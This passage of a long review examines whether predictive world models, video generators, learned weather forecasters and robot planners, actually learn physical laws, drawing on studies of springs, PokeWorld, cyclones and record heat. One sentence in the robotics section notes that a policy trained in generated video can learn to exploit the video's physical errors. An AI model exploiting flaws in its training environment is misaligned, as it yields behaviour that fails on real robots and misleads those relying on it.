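| Stretch when hanging from the ceiling | 9.8 cm | 9.8 cm |
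| Shift under a steady 10 N push | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| Period with 1 kg added | 0.89 s | 0.77 s |

A probe can give misleading results here too. If every block in the training films weighed 1 kg, the stiffness would always equal 4π²/T², and a probe could recover it perfectly from any network that encodes the period T. The same probe would give 100 N/m for block B, half the true value.

One extra number settles the matter. With a force label, the stiffness is the force divided by the shift, and the period then gives the mass. A known added mass Δm works as well, because it lengthens the period from T to T′ and

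k = 4π²·Δm / (T′² − T²)

For block A this gives 39.5/(0.790 − 0.395) = 100 N/m, and for block B it gives 200 N/m. Nobody has to build the spring equation into the model, but the data have to include the force or the added mass.

The same problem appears when a book slides across a table. Friction slows the book at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration of gravity. A book with μ = 0.2 on Earth therefore slows at the same rate as a book with μ = 0.1 on a planet with twice the gravity. In the PhysResponse study, Li and colleagues had to fix the friction before they could estimate gravity from a sliding object. For a similar reason, a planet's own mass cannot be worked out from its path.

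*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Observations are the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, and interventions are the next.

### Hidden density, friction and viscosity

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to robots in *Physically Viable World Models*. They argue that models trained to predict observations fail on the variables that decide the result of an action, such as mass, friction and viscosity, because of their training objective, not their architecture. To show this, they built simulated scenes that look nearly the same but have different hidden physics, and tested three kinds of model on them.

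Thorpe and colleagues showed the language model GPT-5.5 pictures of a ball at the top of a ramp, with a block tower, one or two jelly walls, or a cup of water at the bottom. When the prompt described the release and the collision, GPT-5.5 usually named the right effects, such as momentum transfer and sloshing, but often failed to predict the outcome. For example, it said that the cup might tip and spill, whereas in the simulation the cup did tip and spill. This is weak evidence against the model. A picture doesn't show how heavy the cup is or how rough the table is, so "it might tip" is a sensible answer, and the researchers themselves want models to give conditional answers when a quantity is unknown.

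The video generator LTX-2 failed more plainly. In both of its test scenes, the collisions didn't produce the right motion at all, so hidden variables can't be the main cause of the failure.

The third test fits the argument best. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes a robot's actions as input, had to plan how a robot arm should push a wall. The planner picks the actions whose predicted result has a representation closest to that of a goal picture. When the researchers changed the wall's material to concrete, the planner did not reliably adapt its push. But no planner or person could have adapted from the picture alone.

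Thorpe and colleagues accept that access to the full state, varied interventions, measurements designed for the purpose or strong prior assumptions can make it possible to identify the dynamics. In their demonstration, a simulated robot makes a trial pour of an unknown liquid with a fixed motion. A program then searches for the viscosity that best explains how fast the receiving glass fills, how much liquid stays behind, how much spills and when the first liquid arrives. The robot uses this estimate to pour half of the liquid, tilting the glass for longer if the liquid is thick. The trial pour serves the same purpose as the 10 N push on the springs. The unknown liquid came from the same kind of simulation as the candidates, so estimating the viscosity of a real liquid such as honey would be harder.

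### What a latent model learns about an object it pushes

A model can also miss a quantity that its data do determine. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, separated the two cases with PokeWorld, a simulated world in which a robot finger pushes an object on a flat surface. The object's mass, drag and contact stiffness change from episode to episode, but its appearance doesn't. Each quantity affects a different part of the recording:

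- Drag sets how quickly a gliding object slows down, whatever its mass.
- Mass sets how much a push changes the object's speed.
- Stiffness sets how high and how short the force peak is when the finger hits, and barely affects the object's path.

The researchers first trained a separate network, with the true values as labels, to estimate the three quantities from 16 steps of video, finger motion and touch. On recordings that include contact, it reached an R² of 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. These scores give a rough idea of how much information the recordings contain about each quantity.

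They then trained world models by latent prediction on 4,000 episodes. The models had the same design but differed in their inputs and prediction targets. The table shows how well a linear probe could read each quantity from the trained models, again on recordings with contact.

| Input | Prediction target | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Own representation | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
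| Video, finger motion, touch | Own representation | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Video | Own representation and touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Video, finger motion, touch | Own representation, finger motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The model in the second row received every touch reading, yet a probe found no trace of stiffness in it. The model in the third row never received touch but had to predict it, and a probe could read stiffness from that model. Tan and colleagues attribute this difference to the loss. Under a squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given what the model represents, so representing a quantity lowers the loss only if the quantity changes that average. Stiffness hardly affects where the object goes, but it strongly affects the peak touch reading. When the researchers removed the moments of contact from the touch loss, the probe could no longer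 read stiffness.

Recordings of the springs swinging freely don't contain enough information to determine the stiffness, so only new information can help. PokeWorld's recordings do contain enough, and making the model predict something that depends on the stiffness helped it there.

The prediction horizon matters for a similar reason. A small difference in speed hardly changes the next frame, but it greatly changes the object's position 16 steps later. In one set of video-only models, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead to the next-step prediction raised the R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

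### Readable and used

Probes on video models have not shown whether the models use the information the probes detect. Tan and colleagues could test this because their simulator gives the true effect of each quantity on the object's motion. For each quantity, they calculated the ratio of its effect on the model's forecast to its effect on the true outcome. A ratio of 1 means the two effects match, and a ratio of 0 means the quantity has no effect on the forecast.

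How well a probe could read drag from a model did not predict how well the model forecast the effect of drag. A linear probe read drag from the model in the table's last row much less well than the labelled estimator could. Yet when the object glided freely, the model's forecast glides shortened with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. Another version was trained on extra targets, computed from the simulator, to make the hidden quantities easy to read. A probe read drag from it almost perfectly, but it wrongly forecast longer glides for objects with more drag.

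For mass, the researchers compared forecasts with and without a push, starting from the same moment. The ratio was 0.05 for a basic model and 0.23 for the version with extra targets. Even a model given the true mass as an input reached only 0.56.

The fault seems to lie partly in how the last stage of the model learns. The researchers froze the version with extra targets and trained new sets of output layers on it. One set learned to predict future representations, as before, and another learned to predict the difference between the outcomes of two actions. The first set's error was 0.34 and the second's was 0.19, where predicting no effect would give 1. So the representation contained more information about the effect of a push than the usual training had used.

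The dependence on prediction targets also appeared in recordings of real robots. These recordings don't list masses or stiffnesses, so the researchers tested how well a probe could read the force on the robot's wrist. The R² was 0.91 for an untrained network that received force readings. It fell below zero after ordinary latent prediction, which trains the model to predict only its own representation, but was 0.88 when force was also a training target. PokeWorld is a small test, with three hidden quantities, two dimensions and models of about five million parameters, and larger models may keep more physical information by default.

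### Changing one thing and comparing two videos

Researchers can't train a commercial video generator in PokeWorld, but they can change one condition in a scene and check whether the generated video changes correctly. In PhysResponse, Li and colleagues compared the gravity stated in the prompt with the gravity that best explained the generated motion. Within a scene, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.13 and +0.16 for the ten generators, compared with +0.77 for correct simulated clips measured the same way. So raising the stated gravity had practically no consistent effect on how objects moved.

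They also scored the generators on 51 pairs of scenes with opposite outcomes, like the slower and the faster book, and counted a pair as correct only if both videos were right. The best score was 42.1% of the pairs that could be judged, but those prompts often described the expected outcome. With prompts that didn't, the ten generators scored between 0 and 12%. Flipping a coin for each video would give 25%. The generators did worse, probably because they tend to show the same outcome in both videos, and such a pair always fails.

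A correct outcome is also poor evidence of correct physics. Of 2,385 cases in which the researchers measured both the event and gravity, 929 had the right event despite a large error in gravity, and only 48 had roughly the right gravity but the wrong event. A book will tip a can under a wide range of gravities, so a model can easily get a single event right with the wrong gravity.

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how video generators handle chain reactions. They built 50 simulated scenes with 954 rigid objects and made 2,832 variants by deleting, moving or resizing one object or changing its mass. The simulator gives the true result of each change. For 225 pairs of scenes, they measured two things in the videos from nine open generators: whether the change started or stopped motion where it should, and whether unaffected motion stayed the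 same. On the second measure, where 1 is perfect, the best scores were around 0.25 to 0.30. The generators also did badly on the first. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical despite a change that should have mattered, and others differed in the wrong way.

These results show that the generators can't stand in for a simulator, but they give less evidence of why. In 84.4% of 90 audited videos, the earliest error was a basic failure to keep the scene consistent or to show an expected event. If the first domino never falls, the video can't show whether the generator takes the mass of the fifth into account. Changing a mass also leaves the first frame the same, so the change appears only in the prompt, and the test partly measures whether the generator connects words with motion.

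Most of the lamp generators did much better with edited earthquakes, but they received the ceiling's motion directly instead of having to take the change from a prompt.

### Pushes and collisions in ordinary video

One reply to the objection is that nobody trains a large video model on free swings alone. Real footage is full of people pushing, lifting and dropping things, and many of these events reveal hidden quantities such as mass. If a ball hits two blocks at the same speed, the heavier block moves off more slowly. How much someone strains to lift a suitcase suggests its weight. Few things in ordinary life move for long without contact, so the springs are an unusually bad case.

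Variety helps for the same reason, because each new condition rules out some of the explanations that fitted the old ones. Suppose someone swaps the two blocks, which both had a period of 0.63 s, and films them again. B's block now has a period of 0.89 s on A's spring, and A's block has a period of 0.44 s on B's spring. The square of the period on the same spring is proportional to the mass, so (0.89/0.63)² = 2 means that B's block is twice as heavy as A's. The swap reveals this difference without any measurement of force.

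The reply has a limit. Because F = ma, doubling every mass and force in a scene would leave the accelerations, and so the film, unchanged. Swapping blocks therefore gives the ratio of their masses but can't show whether they weigh 1 and 2 kg or 10 and 20 kg. The ratios are enough to predict the video, but a robot that pushes with a set number of newtons needs the actual masses. Its first push with a known force would be enough to find the scale. Familiar materials can also help, since a litre of water weighs about a kilogram.

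Another difficulty, as with the dashcam footage, is that people on film choose their actions in response to the scene. A mover pushes harder because the wardrobe is heavy, so footage may contain few cases that separate the effect of the push from the effect of the weight.

Natural video probably determines many everyday quantities, at least as ratios, so the objection can't show that video models must fail. PokeWorld suggests that the harder question is whether the training loss is enough to make a model represent those quantities.

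### What a capable agent must have learned

Mathematicians and computer scientists have long suspected that controlling a system well requires a model of it. The good regulator theorem of 1970, often cited as proof, proves much less, because a controller that always does the same thing can satisfy it (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025, *General agents contain world models*). Two newer theorems from Google DeepMind are more informative.

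Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. In a simplified example, an agent bets on whether a cup will tip when a ball hits it. We tell the agent that the cup is full with probability q and otherwise glued to the table, so that it can't tip. If a full cup tips 80% of the time, a good agent should switch its bet from "stays up" to "tips" when q passes 0.625, because the chance of tipping is then 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. We can calculate the 80% from the switching point. With enough bets of this kind under enough changes, we can recover the whole causal model, including which variables affect which. If the agent makes small mistakes, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to their size.

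The assumptions are strong. The agent must know which change has happened and handle every local change to every relevant variable, including random mixtures of changes. The original proof also covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as a forecast or a diagnosis. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the proof in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

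The other theorem, by Richens and colleagues, is about pursuing many goals in one environment. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, an outsider can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

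√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps.

The method again uses the agent's choices. The agent's first action commits it either to the cup tipping at most k times in 100 hits or to the cup tipping more than k times. A capable agent will switch its choice when k is near 80, which shows that the probability of tipping is about 80%. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the estimated probabilities were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

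This proof assumes a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and rules that don't change over time. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. They need no world model, and the researchers proved that nothing can be recovered from their choices. Even the choices of agents with longer-term goals don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Adapting to a changed environment therefore requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

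Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. This extension requires goals stated in terms of the true state, such as "the cup is full". If the goals are about observations, such as "the cup looks full", an optimal agent doesn't need to know the underlying world. If every state looks the same, it doesn't need to know anything about that world.

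That last point is a problem for anyone who uses these theorems to defend video prediction. A video generator's loss compares pixels or compressed pixels, so it scores the generator only on observations. The theorems show that a system which handles many interventions must have the relevant causal knowledge, but not that prediction training produces such a system. Richens and Everitt say explicitly that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. In the spring example, a network must contain the stiffness in some form to predict the effect of every push, but it can't learn the stiffness from free swings alone.

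### An equation or a way of behaving

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what counts as having a law. Some researchers look for the equation, as in the symbolic regression on the orbit transformer, and conclude that the law is missing if they don't find it. For others, a model has the law if it correctly predicts the result of every push, whatever its weights look like.

Physics largely supports the second view. Newton's, Lagrange's and Hamilton's forms of mechanics use different equations and quantities, but they give the same answer for the same spring and the same push, and physicists treat them as one theory. Kepler's rules and Newton's law also look different, but that difference matters because their predictions diverge when the Sun's mass changes.

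Still, a model can predict well within a tested range without having learned the law. A table of 10,000 measured pushes on block A would predict the next push on block A very well but would be useless for block B. The formula F = kx covers any spring once one number, k, is known, so a law has to be compact as well as accurate. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't require compactness, since a list of transition probabilities for each state satisfies it.

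An equation is also easier to check than a network. An engineer can see from F = kx that doubling a spring's stiffness halves its shift under the same force, but needs experiments to find out whether a network's forecasts follow the same rule. This advantage is modest, because the equation doesn't show that a real spring deforms permanently if pulled too hard, and its users had to find that limit by testing. For most purposes, then, the behaviour view seems right, provided that the tests include interventions and go well beyond the training range.

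### Tests that would separate the views

A direct experiment would be to train a network on many simulated springs, with pushes of recorded strength, and then show it a clip of a new spring swinging freely. The clip doesn't determine the stiffness, so the network should respond to a 10 N push with a spread of forecasts. If the stiffness is equally likely to be A's or B's, half the forecasts should show a shift of 0.10 m and half 0.05 m. A network trained to give a single best guess under squared error should answer 0.075 m, which is wrong for both springs.

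If the clip also shows a gentle 2 N push that moves block A by 2 cm and block B by 1 cm, a network that has the law in a usable form should drop one of the two forecasts at once and predict the 10 N push correctly. A network that has only fitted typical swings will keep hedging between the forecasts, or will answer with whichever spring was more common in training. Repeating the test on springs stiffer than any in the training set would show whether the network has learned a general rule or only stored the cases it saw. The test also matches the situation in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, where nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to hold that information in memory.

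For large video generators, the closest equivalent is a pair of opening clips that show an object's weight through an earlier collision and then lead to opposite outcomes. The prompts should not mention the outcome, and the scoring should exclude videos in which an object vanishes, so that basic errors don't obscure the result. Researchers should also score the predicted difference in outcome between two actions taken from the same starting point. In PokeWorld, neither a good probe result nor an accurate continuation of the recorded actions predicted how well a model would respond to a new action.

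Finally, each test needs an estimator trained with labels on the same recordings, like the one Tan and colleagues used. If the estimator finds the hidden quantity but the predictor's forecasts don't depend on it, the problem is the training objective, and longer horizons or different targets may help. If the estimator can't find it either, the recordings probably lack the information, and the next step is to record a force.

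## Predictive models in use: weather forecasts and robots

Weather forecasters and robot engineers act on predictions, so they find out how much it matters in practice when a model lacks a physical law. The forecasters have much better records. Since 2025, Europe's main forecasting centre has run learned models alongside models that solve the equations of the atmosphere, and researchers can check both against the weather that followed.

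### Training on past states of the atmosphere

A learned weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next token. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a current example from Google DeepMind. The model divides the globe into cells about 28 km wide and describes each with six variables at each of 13 heights and six more at the surface, for a total of 84 numbers. The network receives two states six hours apart and outputs the state six hours after the second. Repeating this step 60 times, with earlier outputs fed back in as inputs, gives a 15-day forecast.

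Most of these models train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes it by combining observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the places that no instrument measured. Learned weather models therefore get some physics from their training data, as the lamp generators did from their simulator. Most also start each forecast from an estimate of the atmosphere's state that ECMWF makes in a similar way. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system, AI-DOP, that predicts directly from observations instead.

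Physics is much easier to learn from weather data than from film. Weather data give wind, temperature and humidity directly, whereas a video model has to infer even an object's speed. Most of what the weather data leave out is small in scale, such as individual clouds.

### Learned and physics-based forecasts side by side

On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running a learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). An ensemble is a set of slightly varied forecasts, 51 in this case, that shows the range of possible weather. ECMWF reported that AIFS ENS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature, though it runs at a lower resolution.

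In ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the learned system predicted temperature near the ground better than the physics-based ensemble at every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). But the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting wind speed 10 metres above the ground when ECMWF checked both against weather stations. ECMWF has since upgraded both systems, on the same day in May 2026.

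WeatherNext Cyclones has a clearer lead. Alet and colleagues found that it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time they tested. Its five-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position were off by 230 km on average, against 370 km for ECMWF's. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have begun to use it in their official forecasts.

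### Record heat and the best single guess

Average scores are a poor measure of how well models forecast rare events, and for a while physics-based models seemed to forecast those events better. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared ECMWF's single high-resolution physics run with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Two of the three had lower temperature errors overall than the physics run. But on days that broke a local record for heat, cold or wind, the physics run was more accurate at nearly all lead times, and the learned models' errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

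All three learned models output a single forecast, and training rewards them for predicting an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The table compares a network that outputs the average with one that samples a possible outcome each time.

| Forecast | Average squared error | CRPS | Probability given to a new record |
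|---|---|---|---|
| Always 39 °C | 9 | 3 | 0% |
| 36 °C half the time, 42 °C half the time | 18 | 1.5 | 50% |

The forecast that can never predict a record scores better on squared error, but the one with the correct odds scores better on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which includes the same correction that Li and Wang applied to generated videos. On days that reach 42 °C, the best possible average forecast is 3 °C too low, which would look like a failure to extrapolate even if the forecaster knew the odds exactly.

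Newer learned ensembles train on the CRPS or use diffusion, so they can assign a record its proper probability. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 found otherwise, at least for temperature. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined record heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Three and a half days before the London heat of 19 July 2022, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too cool.

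Much of this gap arose because the physics-based ensemble's members were too similar. A standard statistical correction reduced the share of records the ensemble missed to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. Compared with the uncorrected ensemble, the corrected one scored 14% better at predicting three days ahead whether a record would be broken, and WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better.

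In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold step by step beyond the old records. As the threshold rose, the learned ensembles' advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the ranking of older single-forecast models could reverse when only the dataset used as the truth changed. It is therefore still unsettled which models forecast record winds best.

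Forecasting a local record requires only mild extrapolation, though. A temperature of 40 °C was new for London but not for Madrid, and the same network learns from data for both cities.

### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

To find out whether a learned model has the dynamics of the atmosphere, researchers can disturb it in ways that real weather never does. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from a seasonal average of the whole atmosphere, x̄. The network N would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

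x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

With no disturbance, the average atmosphere now stays the same over time. Any change must come from altering the starting state or from f, a steady input such as extra heat. The researchers ran four tests.

- They heated the tropical atmosphere near 120° east by 0.1 °C a day. Over 20 days, waves spread from there into both hemispheres and were stronger in the winter one.
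- They placed a trough of low pressure in the jet stream over the western Pacific. Storms with fronts developed, and the disturbance spread eastwards.
- They lowered the pressure pattern at one height without adding any matching wind. The air first flowed straight towards the low, then turned until it was nearly circling it after six hours, as the Earth's rotation requires.
- They placed weak lows in the tropical Atlantic. Lows deeper than about 5 hPa (hectopascals, the unit of air pressure) grew into hurricanes and shallower ones did not. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a strong low died away.

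Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents that, but it spread at realistic speeds. The dry hurricane is the best evidence, because no training example contains that intervention and the network still produced the physically correct result. The evidence is qualitative, however, because they compared the results with textbook behaviour and not with the same experiments in a physics-based model.

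### Small errors that grow too slowly

Learned weather models handle very small disturbances wrongly. In the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow fastest and then spread to larger scales, so even a tiny error spoils the forecast within a limited time. Each further reduction in the starting error extends the forecast by less. Physicists call this the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms that in learned models, small errors grow at the same modest rate however small they are.

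Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. This should be practically impossible with the true equations, because friction and mixing erase information. Once two cups of water have reached the same temperature, for example, nobody can tell which one used to be hot. Yet the backward network's predictions stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network's.

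They trace both oddities to what the training data leave out. ERA5 omits the small, fast motions where errors grow quickest, so a network trained on it learns how those motions affect the large patterns on average, but not how rapidly they make errors grow. Pangu-Weather allows a test of this explanation because its developers trained separate networks for different time steps.

| Pangu-Weather's time step | Growth of small errors | Days of useful forecast |
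|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Slow, the same for every size of error | 9.3 |
| 1 hour | Fast, closer to the butterfly effect | 2.0 |

The one-hour network behaves more like the physics but makes much worse forecasts. Part of its decline could come from running a flawed network 24 times a day instead of once. An experiment with the Lorenz 96 system, a small set of equations with slow and fast variables, partly rules this out. When a network with equally short steps saw only the slow variables, its errors still grew slowly, so the missing fast variables mattered in that system.

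A test of physical realism based on error growth would therefore rank Pangu-Weather's networks in the wrong order for forecasting next week's weather. The missing physics may still cause problems in other uses. A model that forecasts next week's weather well may be wrong about a century of warming, because climate models run for decades without new observations to correct them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that models with missing variables have failed to respond correctly to outside changes.

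### Storms stronger than any in training

The hardest test is to leave a whole class of event out of the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the learned model FourCastNet on different parts of ERA5. They measured a storm's strength by the pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The training data for one version included no tropical pressure below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested that version on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

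The version trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range it was trained on. Video generators similarly slowed or sped up a ball to match its nearest training examples. The version without strong storms was as accurate as the others on ordinary global weather, so the usual scores didn't reveal the problem. A version that lost the same number of other examples did fine, so the cause wasn't the loss of a quarter of the training data.

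Networks trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better. A version of FourCastNet trained without any from the western Pacific forecast 3 of 13 Category 5 storms there about as well as the full version did. The training data for all versions also included many storms from outside the tropics, which often have very low pressure too, but these didn't help. Temperature contrasts drive those storms, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat from condensing water. The network seems to apply a mechanism learned in one region to another, but not to extend it to storms stronger than those in its training data. Only one model was tested this way, and newer ensembles trained without strong storms might do better.

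Sun and colleagues also checked a physical balance. Above the lowest layer of air, the pull of low pressure in a cyclone should match the forces from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and f depends on latitude. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from both the full version and the one trained without strong storms violated this balance, but the full version still forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well. Both versions would have failed a test of the balance, so the test would not have shown the difference in their forecasts that matters to somebody deciding whether to evacuate.

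### What fixed the weak winds

Recent learned models forecast the positions of cyclones well but still underestimate their strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the design behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probability forecasts of a storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025. Its peak winds were too low, while the physics-based ensemble's were closer to the reference. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, so the learned models were trained on storms that were too weak.

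For WeatherNext Cyclones, Alet and colleagues changed the data rather than adding equations. The network had to predict the position, wind speed and size of nearly 5,000 real cyclones from an expert database, as well as atmospheric states. The database is about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. The network's wind forecasts three days ahead were 3.75 knots (7 km/h) more accurate than those of HAFS, a US physics-based cyclone model with a far finer grid. Tan and colleagues got a similar benefit in PokeWorld by making a model predict touch.

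### Keeping the equations of motion

A hybrid model solves the equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network for what the grid can't resolve, such as clouds. The best-known is Google's NeuralGCM. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that NeuralGCM misses the butterfly effect too, even though it keeps the equations. Equations on a coarse grid leave out the small motions where errors grow fastest.

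Alet and colleagues cite several other combinations of learned and physics-based models. These predicted a cyclone's track better than physics-based models did and its strength better than learned models did, but none was as accurate as the best operational systems.

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them, which helps if the models make different mistakes. If two forecasts each have a typical error of 100 km and the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of 71 km. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has a typical error of 95 km. Alet and colleagues found that the errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were often less correlated with those of physics-based models than the physics-based models' errors were with one another. Adding it to the Hurricane Center's weighted average improved track forecasts by 28% and wind forecasts by 6%. For wind at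 long lead times, the existing average beat WeatherNext Cyclones alone, so the physics-based models still contribute something that the network lacks.

### Planning a robot's movements by imagining them

A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, but a robot's actions change what its camera will see. A robot can use a predictor to choose among actions like this:

1. An encoder turns the camera picture into a representation, and does the same for a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf.
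2. The planner proposes many short sequences of arm movements.
3. The predictor imagines the result of each sequence.
4. The planner scores each result by its distance from the goal.
5. The robot carries out the first movement of the best sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

Oh points out that a model of how the world responds to actions works for any task, because only the goal changes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a network learns one task by trial and error and has to start again for the next.

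*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that, after training on 62 hours of robot video, the system used this method to grasp and move objects in new environments, although it relied on given subgoals. For example, someone might supply a picture of a cup in the gripper and another of the cup above a shelf. With subgoals, the system only has to predict a short stretch at a time, and a person does the hardest part of the reasoning.

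### Where feedback makes up for a wrong model

Step 5 lets a robot succeed with a model that is clearly wrong. Suppose the robot has to push a cup 10 cm. Its model assumes that the cup moves as far as the gripper pushes, but the cup slips and covers only 80% of the distance. A robot that never looks again stops 2 cm short. One that takes a new picture after each push corrects most of the error:

| Push | Distance left before the push | Distance the cup moves | Distance left after the push |
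|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 8 cm | 2 cm |
| 2 | 2 cm | 1.6 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 3 | 0.4 cm | 0.32 cm | 0.08 cm |

The robot learned nothing about friction, but it corrected its errors using new observations. Forecasting centres make the same kind of correction when they start new forecasts from fresh observations several times a day.

Feedback can't help when one action settles the outcome. A robot can't undo tipping over a glass or crushing an egg, so its model has to get the force right the first time. Feedback would also be of little use with Thorpe and colleagues' concrete wall, because repeated pictures of a wall that doesn't move give little information about how hard to push next.

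Planning also makes a model's errors worse, because the planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 pushes that would all leave a cup 5 cm from the goal, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The push that looks best will seem to end about 1.8 cm from the goal, solely because of its prediction error. The model's average accuracy on recorded actions doesn't reveal this problem, because it doesn't measure the errors on the actions the planner chooses.

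### Practising in a simulator or in generated video

Engineers can also train a policy, a network that maps what the robot senses directly to movements, in a physics simulator. There the policy can practise many times without risk, and every object's mass and position is known. According to *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), simulators simplify the physics to save computation, model soft objects such as cloth poorly, and require people to build each object carefully. These simplifications contribute to the "sim-to-real gap", in which a policy that works in simulation fails on a real robot. Engineers often vary the simulated masses and frictions between runs so that the policy doesn't depend on one wrong value.

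Video models have roughly the opposite strengths. Mei and colleagues write that these models can depict deforming objects realistically without hand-built models, and list four uses in robotics: producing training examples, providing an environment for reinforcement learning, testing policies, and planning. But objects in generated videos still appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways, and a policy trained in such an environment can learn to exploit these errors. If a generated cup sticks to a gripper that never closed, as one developer on the Shanghai panel described, the policy has no reason to learn to close the gripper.

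Robots could therefore use the two sources for different kinds of practice. A simulator is the safer source for firm contact between rigid objects, because it computes the forces. Generated video could supply the variety of real kitchens and crumpled cloth. Mei and colleagues also describe generating videos of failed attempts so that a policy learns how to recover from them. Errors in the exact motion matter less here, provided the generated failure looks like a real one and the correction works on the real robot.

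### Physics scores and working robots

Robot developers have started to combine prediction and control in a single network, called a world-action model, which learns to predict both the coming video frames and the robot's movements. On the panel that 虎嗅网 reported, Zhu Zheng of GigaAI argued that developers should judge these models by their success rate on real robots, across many tasks with few examples of each. The moderator, Tao Dacheng, complained that the field was using too much computing power to make the world look right and too little to make actions work.

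These are developers' opinions, but V-JEPA 2's record supports the view that physics scores are a poor guide to usefulness. The model could plan real grasps even though it barely beat guessing on IntPhys 2. The tasks differ because IntPhys 2 hides objects for long periods, while a robot reaching for a cup usually has it in view and only has to predict which movement brings the gripper closer.

The comparison doesn't extend to tasks involving contact, where a low score on forces would matter. A robot whose model underestimates the effect of a push, as the PokeWorld models did, would probably use the wrong force.

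How much physics a model must get right also depends on the success rate its user needs. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time fails 100 times in 1,000 attempts, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails once. The panel estimated that each tenfold cut in the failure rate doubles the cost. Failures matter more in a factory, which has to pay for them, than in a demonstration, which needs only one good attempt. As common failures are eliminated, rare events such as an unusually heavy box or a wet floor cause a larger share of those that remain.

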